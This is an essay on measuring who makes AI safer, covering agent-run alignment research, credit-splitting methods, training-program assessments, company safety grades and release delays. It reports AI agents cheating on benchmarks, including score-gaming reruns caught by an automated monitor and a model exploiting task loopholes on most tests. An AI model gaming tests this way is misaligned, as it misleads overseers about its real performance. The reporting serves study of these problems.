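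Chen and colleagues tested agents on ten problems, including deception and flattery. For seven of these, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long, at about $4 an hour each, costs roughly $130 in AI fees, not counting chips.

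The comparison was unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But the result suggests that agents can search through many methods cheaply once somebody has decided what to measure.

Starting Chen and colleagues' agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), by contrast, found that humans were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. The findings may differ because Chen and colleagues gave their agents tests to optimize against, whereas the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* had to help create new tests.

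Much of the checking in the study by Chen and colleagues was also automated. One copy of Claude read each method's code before the agent could run it, and an automated monitor searched the records afterwards for cheating. It found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, most of them attempts to get a better score by rerunning the same method. The true number could be higher, since nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed.

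*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that errors in AI-made research will be harder to catch than human errors. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file in a way that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes because they share the same training.

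Shared mistakes make a count of AI-written studies misleading. Suppose 100 studies each estimate how safe a model is, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of

100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 9 independent studies.

Human studies also share errors, so the same correction applies to them, but probably with a lower correlation.

### Who gets credit for the AI's work

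Researchers who use AI mostly credit themselves. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, then checked all the output and took responsibility for it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the research post by Wen, Qiu and colleagues behind Anthropic's April results, lists five human authors, although AI agents came up with the winning methods.

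This is reasonable when the person chose the question, checked the answer and would have to correct any mistakes, but less so when someone starts 50 agents and submits whatever they produce. Reviewers then have to spend time on the agents' work, and the person has contributed little except money.

The lab that built the model also has a claim to credit, but a weak one if the user paid for the model, much as chip makers aren't credited with a share of papers written on computers. If the lab gave the AI time away, it made a donation, which is better valued at the price of the AI time than at the cost of equivalent human work. For example, $1,000 of credits buys 250 agent-hours at $4 an hour. If the agent did the work of a human researcher who costs $150 an hour, the replacement cost method for volunteers' time would value the gift at $37,500, but the recipient could have bought the same help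 for $1,000.

If nobody is credited for the AI's share, researcher-years still measure human work. A volunteer who spends ten hours directing agents that run for 250 hours is counted as giving ten hours. But this hides differences in what people got done. The simplest solution is to report human hours, spending on AI and the amount of human checking separately.

### Does cheap AI help volunteers catch up?

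Early evidence suggested that AI helps beginners most. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomized trials with 4,867 developers and found that an AI coding assistant increased the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with larger gains for less experienced developers. But a study of newer tools by He and colleagues found similar gains at most levels of seniority. Neither study covered volunteers, who may have less time to learn the tools and may have to pay for them. By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per developer on one AI tool.

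Labs can also use AI on a scale that no volunteer group could afford. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Yet human code review holds up labs as well as open projects. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that it has become the limit on the company's progress. A lab can hire more reviewers, whereas Inspect Evals, already short of engineers' time, stopped accepting code for new tests.

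Cheap AI probably narrows the gap between volunteers and labs for research on small open models and widens it for research that needs unreleased models or thousands of chips. Chen and colleagues published their code and tests, so a volunteer could repeat the search on one of the ten problems for about $960 in AI fees (five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each) plus the rent of a few chips. But the volunteer could not repeat the experiment on the unreleased early version of Claude. In that experiment, agents brought the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65 percent in about 60 hours, close to the 72 percent of the version Anthropic released.

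## Dividing credit for joint work

A volunteer who repeats a lab's published experiment relies on the lab for code, on a reviewer to catch mistakes and perhaps on a course instructor who first explained the problem. All of them can truthfully say they helped, but the credit they claim may add up to more than the experiment achieved. Fractional counting avoids this by giving each author an equal share of the credit for a paper, whether or not the paper would have existed without that author.

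A counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or group. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every estimate of the contribution relies partly on judgment.

### Would someone else have done it?

Suppose the person hired for a safety job at an AI lab does work worth 10 units a year, and the runner-up would have done work worth 9. If the runner-up leaves the field, and the person hired would otherwise have gone into advertising, the person hired adds 1 unit a year, not 10. This is known as replaceability. The easier it is to find somebody equally good, the less the person hired adds.

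But the runner-up may stay in the field. If she takes a nonprofit job that would otherwise have stood empty, and does work worth 6 there, the new employee's contribution is

10 + 6 − 9 = 7 units.

If the nonprofit could have hired someone else, that person also has to go elsewhere, and the chain continues until somebody leaves the field or fills an empty post. The new employee's other options also matter. Someone who gave up university research worth 8 units to join the lab would contribute 7 − 8 = −1 units, so the field would have been slightly better off if they had stayed.

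Some posts do stay vacant. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a review by Weronika Żurek suggesting that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If so, a senior manager who fills a post that would have been vacant for a year adds nearly a year's work. Employers could test whether this shortage exists by publishing how long vacancies last and why searches fail.

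Volunteers often do work that nobody else would. AISafety.com listed 14 volunteer projects that had no one to run them. Someone who takes over one of these gets counterfactual credit for everything it achieves from then on, or only for what it achieves in the first six months if another volunteer would have taken over after that. But a project may have no one to run it because it isn't worth doing. One volunteer's work can also delay another's, as pull requests could at Inspect Evals, where engineers had too little time to review code.

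Accounting for replaceability can shrink the gap in contribution between paid staff and volunteers. If an employee works 2,000 hours a year and is 5 percent better than the runner-up for the job, who left the field, the employee adds the equivalent of 100 hours. A volunteer who spends two hours a week for 50 weeks on a task nobody else would do also adds 100 hours, if those hours are equally useful.

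### The AI Safety Camp assessment

AI Safety Camp is a part-time program in which small teams work on a research project under a mentor. In January 2024, Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research estimated how many participants had become safety researchers because of the camp. The camp's organizers commissioned the work for $10,000. Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organizers could comment before publication.

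Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from three online camps. They found 21 who had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. To account for people who would have entered the field anyway, they set aside those with earlier research experience in AI or a related subject. That left eight people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

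They also sent a survey to participants from all the camps, and 24 people replied. Four of them (17 percent) called the camp pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate is four out of 249, or 1.6 percent. Holton and Yagudin trusted the career tracking more and estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants become researchers because of the camp.

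The organizers planned to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. The cost per new researcher would be

| Share who become researchers because of the camp | If the camp costs $60,000 | If the camp costs $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

The assessment's summary gives a cost of $12,000 to $30,000, which leaves out the lowest and highest of its four estimates. Holton and Yagudin didn't calculate the bottom row, which uses the lowest rate from their survey. For comparison, they found that grants for people learning to do safety research averaged $53,000 a year.

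Research experience is a rough guide to what people would have done without the camp. Judged by experience, a physics student who had already decided on a career in AI safety would count as one of the camp's successes, while a machine learning researcher whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety would not. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed the camp. Eight is also a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent even if they judged every case correctly.

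The survey is weaker evidence. One of the people who called the camp pivotal was Leech, a director of the firm doing the assessment. The survey also had only 24 replies, so each one changes the result by about four percentage points.

The assessment also doesn't measure the quality of the new researchers' work, or whether they took jobs from equally good applicants. In the online discussion, an attempt to convert the result into QARYs first gave 333 per $1 million, then about 75 after a reader's corrections.

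Even so, of the 17 training programs that Thomas-Walters audited, only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, suggested that the camp did so because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had less reason to.

### One career, several programs

A reader of the assessment described leaving a job and starting out at AI Safety Camp, where mentors led them to EleutherAI's online community. The reader then took an introductory course, completed two rounds of MATS and received a grant for independent research. If each program counted this person as a new researcher, the field would seem to have gained several people instead of one.

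Apollo Research has a similar history. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, says it would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's organizers list the jobs that alumni went on to, including two as founders and four as employees of Apollo. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, quotes Hobbhahn also crediting personal grants, encouragement from other researchers and the donors who provided Apollo's first funding. He may be right about all four, but if Apollo needed each of them, each has a counterfactual contribution equal to all of Apollo's value, and the contributions add up to four times that value.

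Kidd recommends judging each program by how well it does its own part, such as turning people who understand the problem into people who can get hired. Funders would then pay for whichever stage is limiting the others. One of the camp's organizers rejected this because people don't move through the programs in a fixed order. Some attend the camp more than once, and one project leader came back the next year as a participant.

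Another solution is to make the shares add up to 100 percent. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, asked 242 people doing or considering work it saw as important to the long-term future to name up to four things that had most increased their positive impact. The 217 who took part gave 867 answers. Open Philanthropy credited each organization with its share of the total, and an answer that named two organizations gave half a point to each.

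The ranking still depended somewhat on how Open Philanthropy asked the question. It also counted every influence people mentioned, asked them to rate 34 influences, and had them pick their top three, and the results differed somewhat. It then gave more weight to people whose careers it expected to do more good. This raised OpenAI's scores substantially because OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Open Philanthropy advised readers to ignore its own place in the ranking, partly because it couldn't tell whether people were crediting it for programs it had only funded.

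Shares from this survey aren't comparable with those from Coefficient Giving's later survey, in which 25 percent of people named a university group and 20 percent named 80,000 Hours. Each person could name four influences, so those percentages can total as much as 400.

### What alumni say

Most programs rely on asking former participants what difference the program made. In 2024 MATS published answers from 72 alumni, 46 percent of those it trained in its first four rounds. Seventy-eight percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

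Only 68 percent of the 72 alumni who replied, or about 49 people, had published any alignment research. If the 78 percent who answered "possibly" or "probably" is a share of those 49, about 38 people gave one of those answers. There were about 157 alumni in total, so the share falls to 24 percent if MATS made no difference to those who didn't reply. That is probably too low, but it shows how much the result depends on the missing answers. Combining "possibly" with "probably" also makes the result hard to interpret, because someone who saw a one-in-five chance could honestly answer "possibly".

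Kidd says that MATS mainly tries to help people become good researchers sooner, and that many of them would have entered the field anyway. In the survey, 10 percent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. A program that starts someone's career six months earlier adds roughly half a year of research, while one that brings in someone who would never have joined may add decades, a difference that is lost if both are counted as one new researcher.

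Thomas-Walters also notes that 30 percent of alumni said they would have attended MATS without a stipend. People that motivated may be the most likely to have entered the field without help. But they may also have expected to learn a lot from MATS, so their answer doesn't show that it had little effect on them.

In a later survey, MATS asked how the program had helped. Of 106 alumni, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills let people do more, whereas a stronger resume may only help someone get a job ahead of an equally good applicant. It also saves the employer time choosing between applicants. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni are more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

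### Comparing fellows with applicants who just missed out

None of the 17 programs in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison between participants and similar people who didn't take part. Most could make one from their own records, because they score applicants and reject many of them. People just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally promising, so a later difference between them is probably due to the program.

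Suppose 100 applicants barely got into a program and 100 barely missed out. Eighteen months later, 60 of the first group and 45 of the second work in AI safety. An alumni survey would show that 60 percent had found safety jobs, but the program would be responsible for only 15 of those 60. With just 200 people, the estimate is also imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 percentage points. Many programs take far fewer people, so Thomas-Walters suggests combining their data.

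The comparison can also exaggerate a program's effect. If a fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to a rejected applicant, fellows gain one job and rejected applicants lose one, but the field gains nothing. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programs to ask employers whom they would have hired instead. 80,000 Hours has come closest to this, noting 15 placements in which the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

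Someone who works with the training program ML4Good objected that a comparison at the cutoff would leave out the best three people in a group of 15, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. When another reader raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the program. Both points are plausible. The comparison can help a funder decide whether a program should take ten more people, but not whether the program should exist.

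Admitting some applicants by lottery would give better evidence. Kidd opposed a lottery for MATS because its mentors volunteer their time and choose whom they work with, and because the results would take too long. Neither objection applies to comparing past applicants. Apart Research, whose programs narrow from thousands of hackathon participants to about a hundred fellows, could make the same kind of comparison with people who nearly became fellows.

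### The Shapley value

The Shapley value gives each party a share of a joint result equal to the average amount that party adds across every order in which the parties could join. It comes from Lloyd Shapley's work on game theory, the mathematics of cooperation and conflict.

Suppose a lab working alone would fix 6 serious flaws in its models this year, and volunteers working alone would fix 2. Together they would fix 12, because the volunteers notice flaws that the lab's staff overlook, and the staff can repair flaws that the volunteers can't.

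Without the volunteers there would have been 6 fixes, so their counterfactual contribution is 12 − 6 = 6. The lab's is 12 − 2 = 10. These add up to 16, four more than the number of flaws they fixed. The Shapley value divides the 12 like this:

| Order of joining | Lab adds | Volunteers add |
|---|---|---|
| Lab first | 6 | 12 − 6 = 6 |
| Volunteers first | 12 − 2 = 10 | 2 |
| Average | 8 | 4 |

Each party gets what it could have done alone, plus half of the four extra fixes that came from working together.

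Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people who try to maximize their counterfactual credit can choose worse projects. Imagine two donors with $1,000 each. Together they could pay for a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each could pay for a separate project that does 10. The joint project needs both donors, so each can claim all 15 units. Donors who want the most counterfactual credit will choose it, although the separate projects would do 20 units in total. With Shapley values, each donor gets 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both choose the separate projects.

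Counterfactual credit can also disappear when people do the same work independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so the world would still have had it without one of them, and neither gets any counterfactual credit. The Shapley value gives them half each. It would also split the credit equally between two volunteers who separately report the same flaw on the same day.

Sempere applies this to harm as well. If ten people release copies of a dangerous AI model, and the first release does all the damage, each can say the damage would have happened anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the responsibility. A company makes the same excuse when it defends releasing a model's weights by saying its rivals would soon release something similar.

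### Combinations nobody has seen

In the example of the lab and the volunteers, an observer could count the 12 fixes they made together, but the 6 the lab would have made alone and the 2 the volunteers would have made alone are guesses. If the lab alone would have made 10, the Shapley values change from 8 for the lab and 4 for the volunteers to 10 and 2. If instead the volunteers could have fixed nothing without the lab, the values become 9 and 3. The lab and the volunteers each have a reason to exaggerate what they could have done alone.

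The number of guesses grows quickly with the number of parties. Counterfactual contributions for 20 parties require estimates of 20 results, each with one party missing. Shapley values for the same 20 require a result for every possible combination, more than a million in all. Sempere provides an online calculator and notes that programs can save time by sampling some of the combinations, but somebody still has to supply a value for each one sampled.

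The result also depends on how contributors are grouped into parties. Suppose the lab consists of two teams, and neither can fix anything without the other's help. If each team counts as a separate party, each gets 4.33, and the volunteers' share falls from 4 to 3.33, though everyone has done the same work. In a similar example from Sempere about vaccination in India, a charity's credit falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when ten government agencies count as separate parties.

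Sempere's hiring example has another odd result. An organization has a post worth 100 units and three equally good applicants who would otherwise do nothing useful. The organization's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33, so the two people who don't get the job each receive as much credit as the one who does all the work.

### Deciding what to do next

Shapley values can be a poor guide to the next decision. Suppose one of Sempere's two donors has already given $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back. The other donor can either complete that project, which does 15 units of good, or fund a separate one, which does 10. The second donor's Shapley value would be 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the separate one, so choosing the project with the higher Shapley value would do 5 fewer units of good.

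Defenders of Shapley values answer that the first donor's choice is now fixed, so it should count as part of the situation, not a party's decision. The second donor is then the only party, and their Shapley value equals their counterfactual contribution. This gives the right answer, but only by returning to counterfactual reasoning. It is also harder to apply when funders make new decisions every year. If one funder always pays for whatever the other leaves out, neither funder's choices are fixed.

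*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. That goes too far, because Shapley values can hide what a funder most needs to know. Suppose one researcher attended both AI Safety Camp and MATS:

| What the researcher needed | Counterfactual credit for each program | Shapley value for each program |
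|---|---|---|
| Both programs | 1 researcher | ½ researcher |
| Either program | 0 | ½ researcher |

The Shapley values are the same whether the researcher needed both programs or either one was enough. But closing one program would have lost the field a researcher only in the first case.

Both methods also divide credit for work already done. They don't measure what the next volunteer would add, which could be nothing if the lab's staff are too busy to fix every flaw that volunteers report.

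## Whether the measures show who makes AI safer

Hours, papers and shares of credit all stop short of reduced risk. A few people have tried to estimate that last step.

### A calculator for safety careers

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published a calculator for the value of a career in AI safety. The student was choosing between safety research and starting a company to donate the profits, and wanted to know how large a donation would do as much good as one more researcher. The answer was a donation of $5.1 million a year to the charities that GiveWell recommends, which save lives cheaply.

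| Input | Default value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Supposedly Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
| Fall in that risk per doubling of research effort | 5% | An online comment |
| One new researcher's work | 1.7 quality-adjusted researcher-years | Norwegian data on academics' output |
| The whole field's work | 15,000 such years | The student's estimate |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% | The student's judgment |
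| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion | Birth rates and the risk of other disasters |
| Cost of saving a life through charity | $5,400 | GiveWell's figures, adjusted |

Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is 0.000163 of a doubling, so the researcher saves

0.000163 × 0.05 × 0.0075 × 0.3 × 90 billion = 1,650 lives,

worth $8.9 million at $5,400 each. The student reported $13.6 million for the whole career, so the spreadsheet apparently differs from the description.

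A member of Samotsvety then pointed out that the group had put the risk at 25 percent, not 0.75 percent. The student couldn't remember where the lower figure came from, and had probably not checked it while using Claude to find sources. Using 25 percent and changing nothing else raises the result 33-fold, to about $170 million a year. The student now endorses the calculation only as an example of what very skeptical assumptions imply.

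There is even less evidence for the 5 percent figure, which the student acknowledged has no empirical basis. McAleese's count of technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, but nobody can check whether the increase reduced the risk by 5 percent, because AI also became far more capable in those years.

Correcting these inputs wouldn't help compare volunteers with labs, because the calculator multiplies everyone's researcher-years by the same numbers. In the invented comparison, 100 volunteers supplied 3 QARYs and four lab scientists supplied 2.4, so the volunteers' total would still be 25 percent higher after conversion into lives. The only input that could differ between the groups is the share of work that nobody else would have done, which is also a guess.

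### Asking researchers what research is worth

In 2022, Sempere, who proposed using Shapley values to divide credit, ran an experiment in which six researchers connected with effective altruism compared pieces of research two at a time. They judged how many times as valuable one was as the other, without measuring value in hours or lives. An app turned each person's answers into a scale.

The researchers' estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Individuals also contradicted themselves. Someone might call paper A ten times as valuable as B and B ten times as valuable as C, which implies that A is 100 times as valuable as C, but then call A only 20 times as valuable as C. Six people are a small sample, but with disagreement this large, the choice of judge would determine whether volunteers or lab scientists scored higher, even if one group's work were 25 percent more valuable.

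### Grades for AI companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a twice-yearly report card on AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. For the July edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. They used public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas.

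| Company | Score (A = 4.0) | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. It counts for a sixth of the score, the same as information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+. Anthropic and OpenAI would tie if the score counted only existential safety.

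The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and that a company with poor safety practices is hard to tell from one that keeps good practices secret. It didn't assess how much companies spend to protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. One of the 37 indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, contrasts Anthropic's first place with reports linking its technology to a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the system had been used. The experts did criticize Anthropic's military work, but military use is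 one of nine indicators in one of six areas. If the experts had weighted those nine equally, it would make up about 2 percent of the overall score.

### Do the grades follow staff numbers?

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical safety staff they had, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". For a rough comparison, McAleese's estimates for 2025 are 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The institute's grades rank these four companies in the same order, except that OpenAI is ahead of Google DeepMind.

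This is weak evidence of a link, because four companies in random order would match the grades at least this well one time in six. Replacing McAleese's 15 for OpenAI with Kolter's 200 would put OpenAI at the top of the staff list, and the order by staff would again differ from the order by grade by a single swap.

The grades also depend partly on staffing. Some experts gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly higher grades for having dedicated safety teams, and the institute faulted xAI for showing no sign of a meaningful one. If grades rose with staff numbers, that would be partly because the experts chose to reward staffing. Volunteers aren't graded, and if they find flaws through a bug bounty, the company gets credit for running the bounty.

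### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

Testing the models avoids relying on what companies disclose about their practices. But a model can do well on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed this for about half of the benchmarks it examined.

They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine 26 chat models' results on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as math and reading, into a single capability score for each model. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then compared how the models ranked on this score and on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

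| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
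| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −88% |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82 percent. In this sample, TruthfulQA scores correlated with general ability nearly as strongly as the two exams' math scores correlate with each other.

Suppose a lab's new model scores 73 on a truthfulness test and its old one scored 55. If other models as capable as the new one average 70, and 55 was average for models as capable as the old one, then greater capability explains 15 of the 18 points gained, and the lab's safety staff can claim credit for at most three.

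Small choices in scoring can matter a lot. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy because it also rewards models for getting answers right. A measure of only calibration error had a 20.1 percent correlation with accuracy.

When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general ability, they may improve without any safety work, since a larger model would probably score better anyway. The correlation doesn't measure how important truthfulness is or how good a benchmark is. More capable models did worse on the weapons benchmark, so the same increase in ability can raise one safety score and lower another. The models in the study are now old, and correlations for current ones may differ.

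Rankings of newer models still depend on the test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that the startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it was processing, with attackers succeeding 2.3 percent of the time. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated on 62.8 percent of tests for exploiting loopholes in a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 0.8 percent. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. But its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

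### When safety work adds to the risk

A safety researcher can also make AI more dangerous. Training on human feedback, for example, makes chatbots more useful as well as safer. One reader of the student's calculator believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The reader also suspected that work on today's models was crowding out work on controlling far more powerful ones.

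Safety work can also give false reassurance. Researchers who exaggerate their results may persuade people that the problem is nearly solved. A critic of 80,000 Hours' job board, which lists jobs at AI companies, argued that the companies use alignment research to look responsible. This image could help them avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers, who then make the models more powerful.

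In the discussion that followed, a defender of safety jobs at AI companies replied that somebody worried about AI should be there to see what is going on, that colleagues who eat lunch with a safety researcher may take the risks more seriously, and that only an insider can blow the whistle. The critic accepted that safety staff might do more good than harm if some of them blew the whistle, but doubted that they would.

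*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends building advanced AI as a way to make it safer. Amodei argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety methods and match its practices to attract staff. He asks Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He admits that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

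In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and that even its own practices are woefully inadequate. He also worries that recruits may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants them to.

A leading company's influence can also lower standards. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier safety commitments. One of the experts who graded the companies thought Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. If Anthropic gets credit when rivals copy its good practices, it should also take some blame when they copy its bad ones, though the other companies had their own commercial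 reasons to weaken their promises.

The student suggested including harm in the calculator by assuming a 90 percent chance that each doubling of research cuts the risk by 10 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it raises the risk by 10 percent. The expected cut is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 percent.

Accounting for the chance that work does harm can reverse a ranking. Suppose the four lab scientists supply 4.8 QARYs and have a 30 percent chance of doing as much harm as they hope to do good, while the volunteers supply 3 QARYs and have a 10 percent chance. If each group otherwise does the good it hopes to do, the expected contribution is about 1.9 QARYs for the scientists and 2.4 for the volunteers.

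Scientists: 4.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.9

Volunteers: 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4

If safety work has a 50 percent chance of doing harm, its expected value is zero no matter how many hours people spend on it. The reader who raised this problem thought adjusting such numbers mattered less than working out why past safety work did harm and how to avoid doing the same again.

### Who can stop a release

Safety staff can find a danger and still fail to stop a release. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group, and Meta's safety framework gives the board no power over releases. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether anyone can halt a release independently of the top executives.

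A company might have 200 safety staff who catch 90 percent of dangerous flaws before release, but if executives overrule them half the time, they keep only 45 percent of the flaws from reaching the public. Another company might have ten safety staff who catch only 60 percent but can block any release, so they stop every flaw they find. The smaller team prevents more harm. A headcount would not show this, or the loss if executives took away the smaller team's veto.

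Evaluators' independence from the company matters too. OpenAI told the institute that outside evaluators need its approval to publish what they find before a model's release. METR published findings after OpenAI's review and said the changes hadn't affected its conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of outside tests and has the final say on what they include. OpenAI also said that outside testing of its model finished only after employees had begun using it widely, too late to prevent harm from that use.

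Mowshowitz reports that evaluators aren't getting all the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

A volunteer who finds a flaw in a released model can usually publish it without permission. This freedom can make an hour of a volunteer's work more valuable than an hour of work inside the company, particularly when the finding would embarrass the company. The freedom matters less if the volunteer lacks the access to find anything serious, or hopes to work for the company one day.

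### What a six-week delay is worth

Executives can also affect risk with a decision that takes little of anyone's time. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Amodei said no incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and better protect its model weights. Smaller-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

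Both outlets report that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* says more than 100 had already moved. Adding 100 people would raise Glass.ai's March count of Anthropic's safety workers by 84 percent. The delay would add nobody to the count, yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough unless companies also slowed the growth of AI's abilities.

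The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Most research continues while the company waits, so six weeks without pretraining delays progress by far less than six weeks.

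Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later if Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The estimates don't confirm each other, because they are for different milestones and share a model.

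A delay can be converted into staff time by asking how much safety work people could do in the extra days. With McAleese's 604 technical staff, three days are worth

604 × 3 ÷ 365 = 5 full-time years,

and two days are worth about 3.3. By this reckoning, Anthropic's decision added about as much working time as a hundred volunteers who each give two hours a week for a year. A delay of 37 days would add 61 full-time years. The conversion assumes that people use the extra time as well as any other time and that rivals don't speed up in response. It also leaves out any benefit from better security or alignment in the delayed model, which was Anthropic's stated reason for waiting.

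Outsiders can't easily check that Anthropic delayed a training run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying the run by more than a month, and the post argues that the date did move, because a false statement in a filing carries legal risk. But the run might have started late anyway if the security work wasn't ready, and then the announcement would deserve little credit.

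### Why ranking volunteers against labs misleads

Volunteers and labs often do different parts of the same job, so the value of each group's work depends on how much the other does. If each volunteer reports two distinct flaws a year and each engineer at a lab can repair 20, one engineer can repair all the flaws that ten volunteers report.

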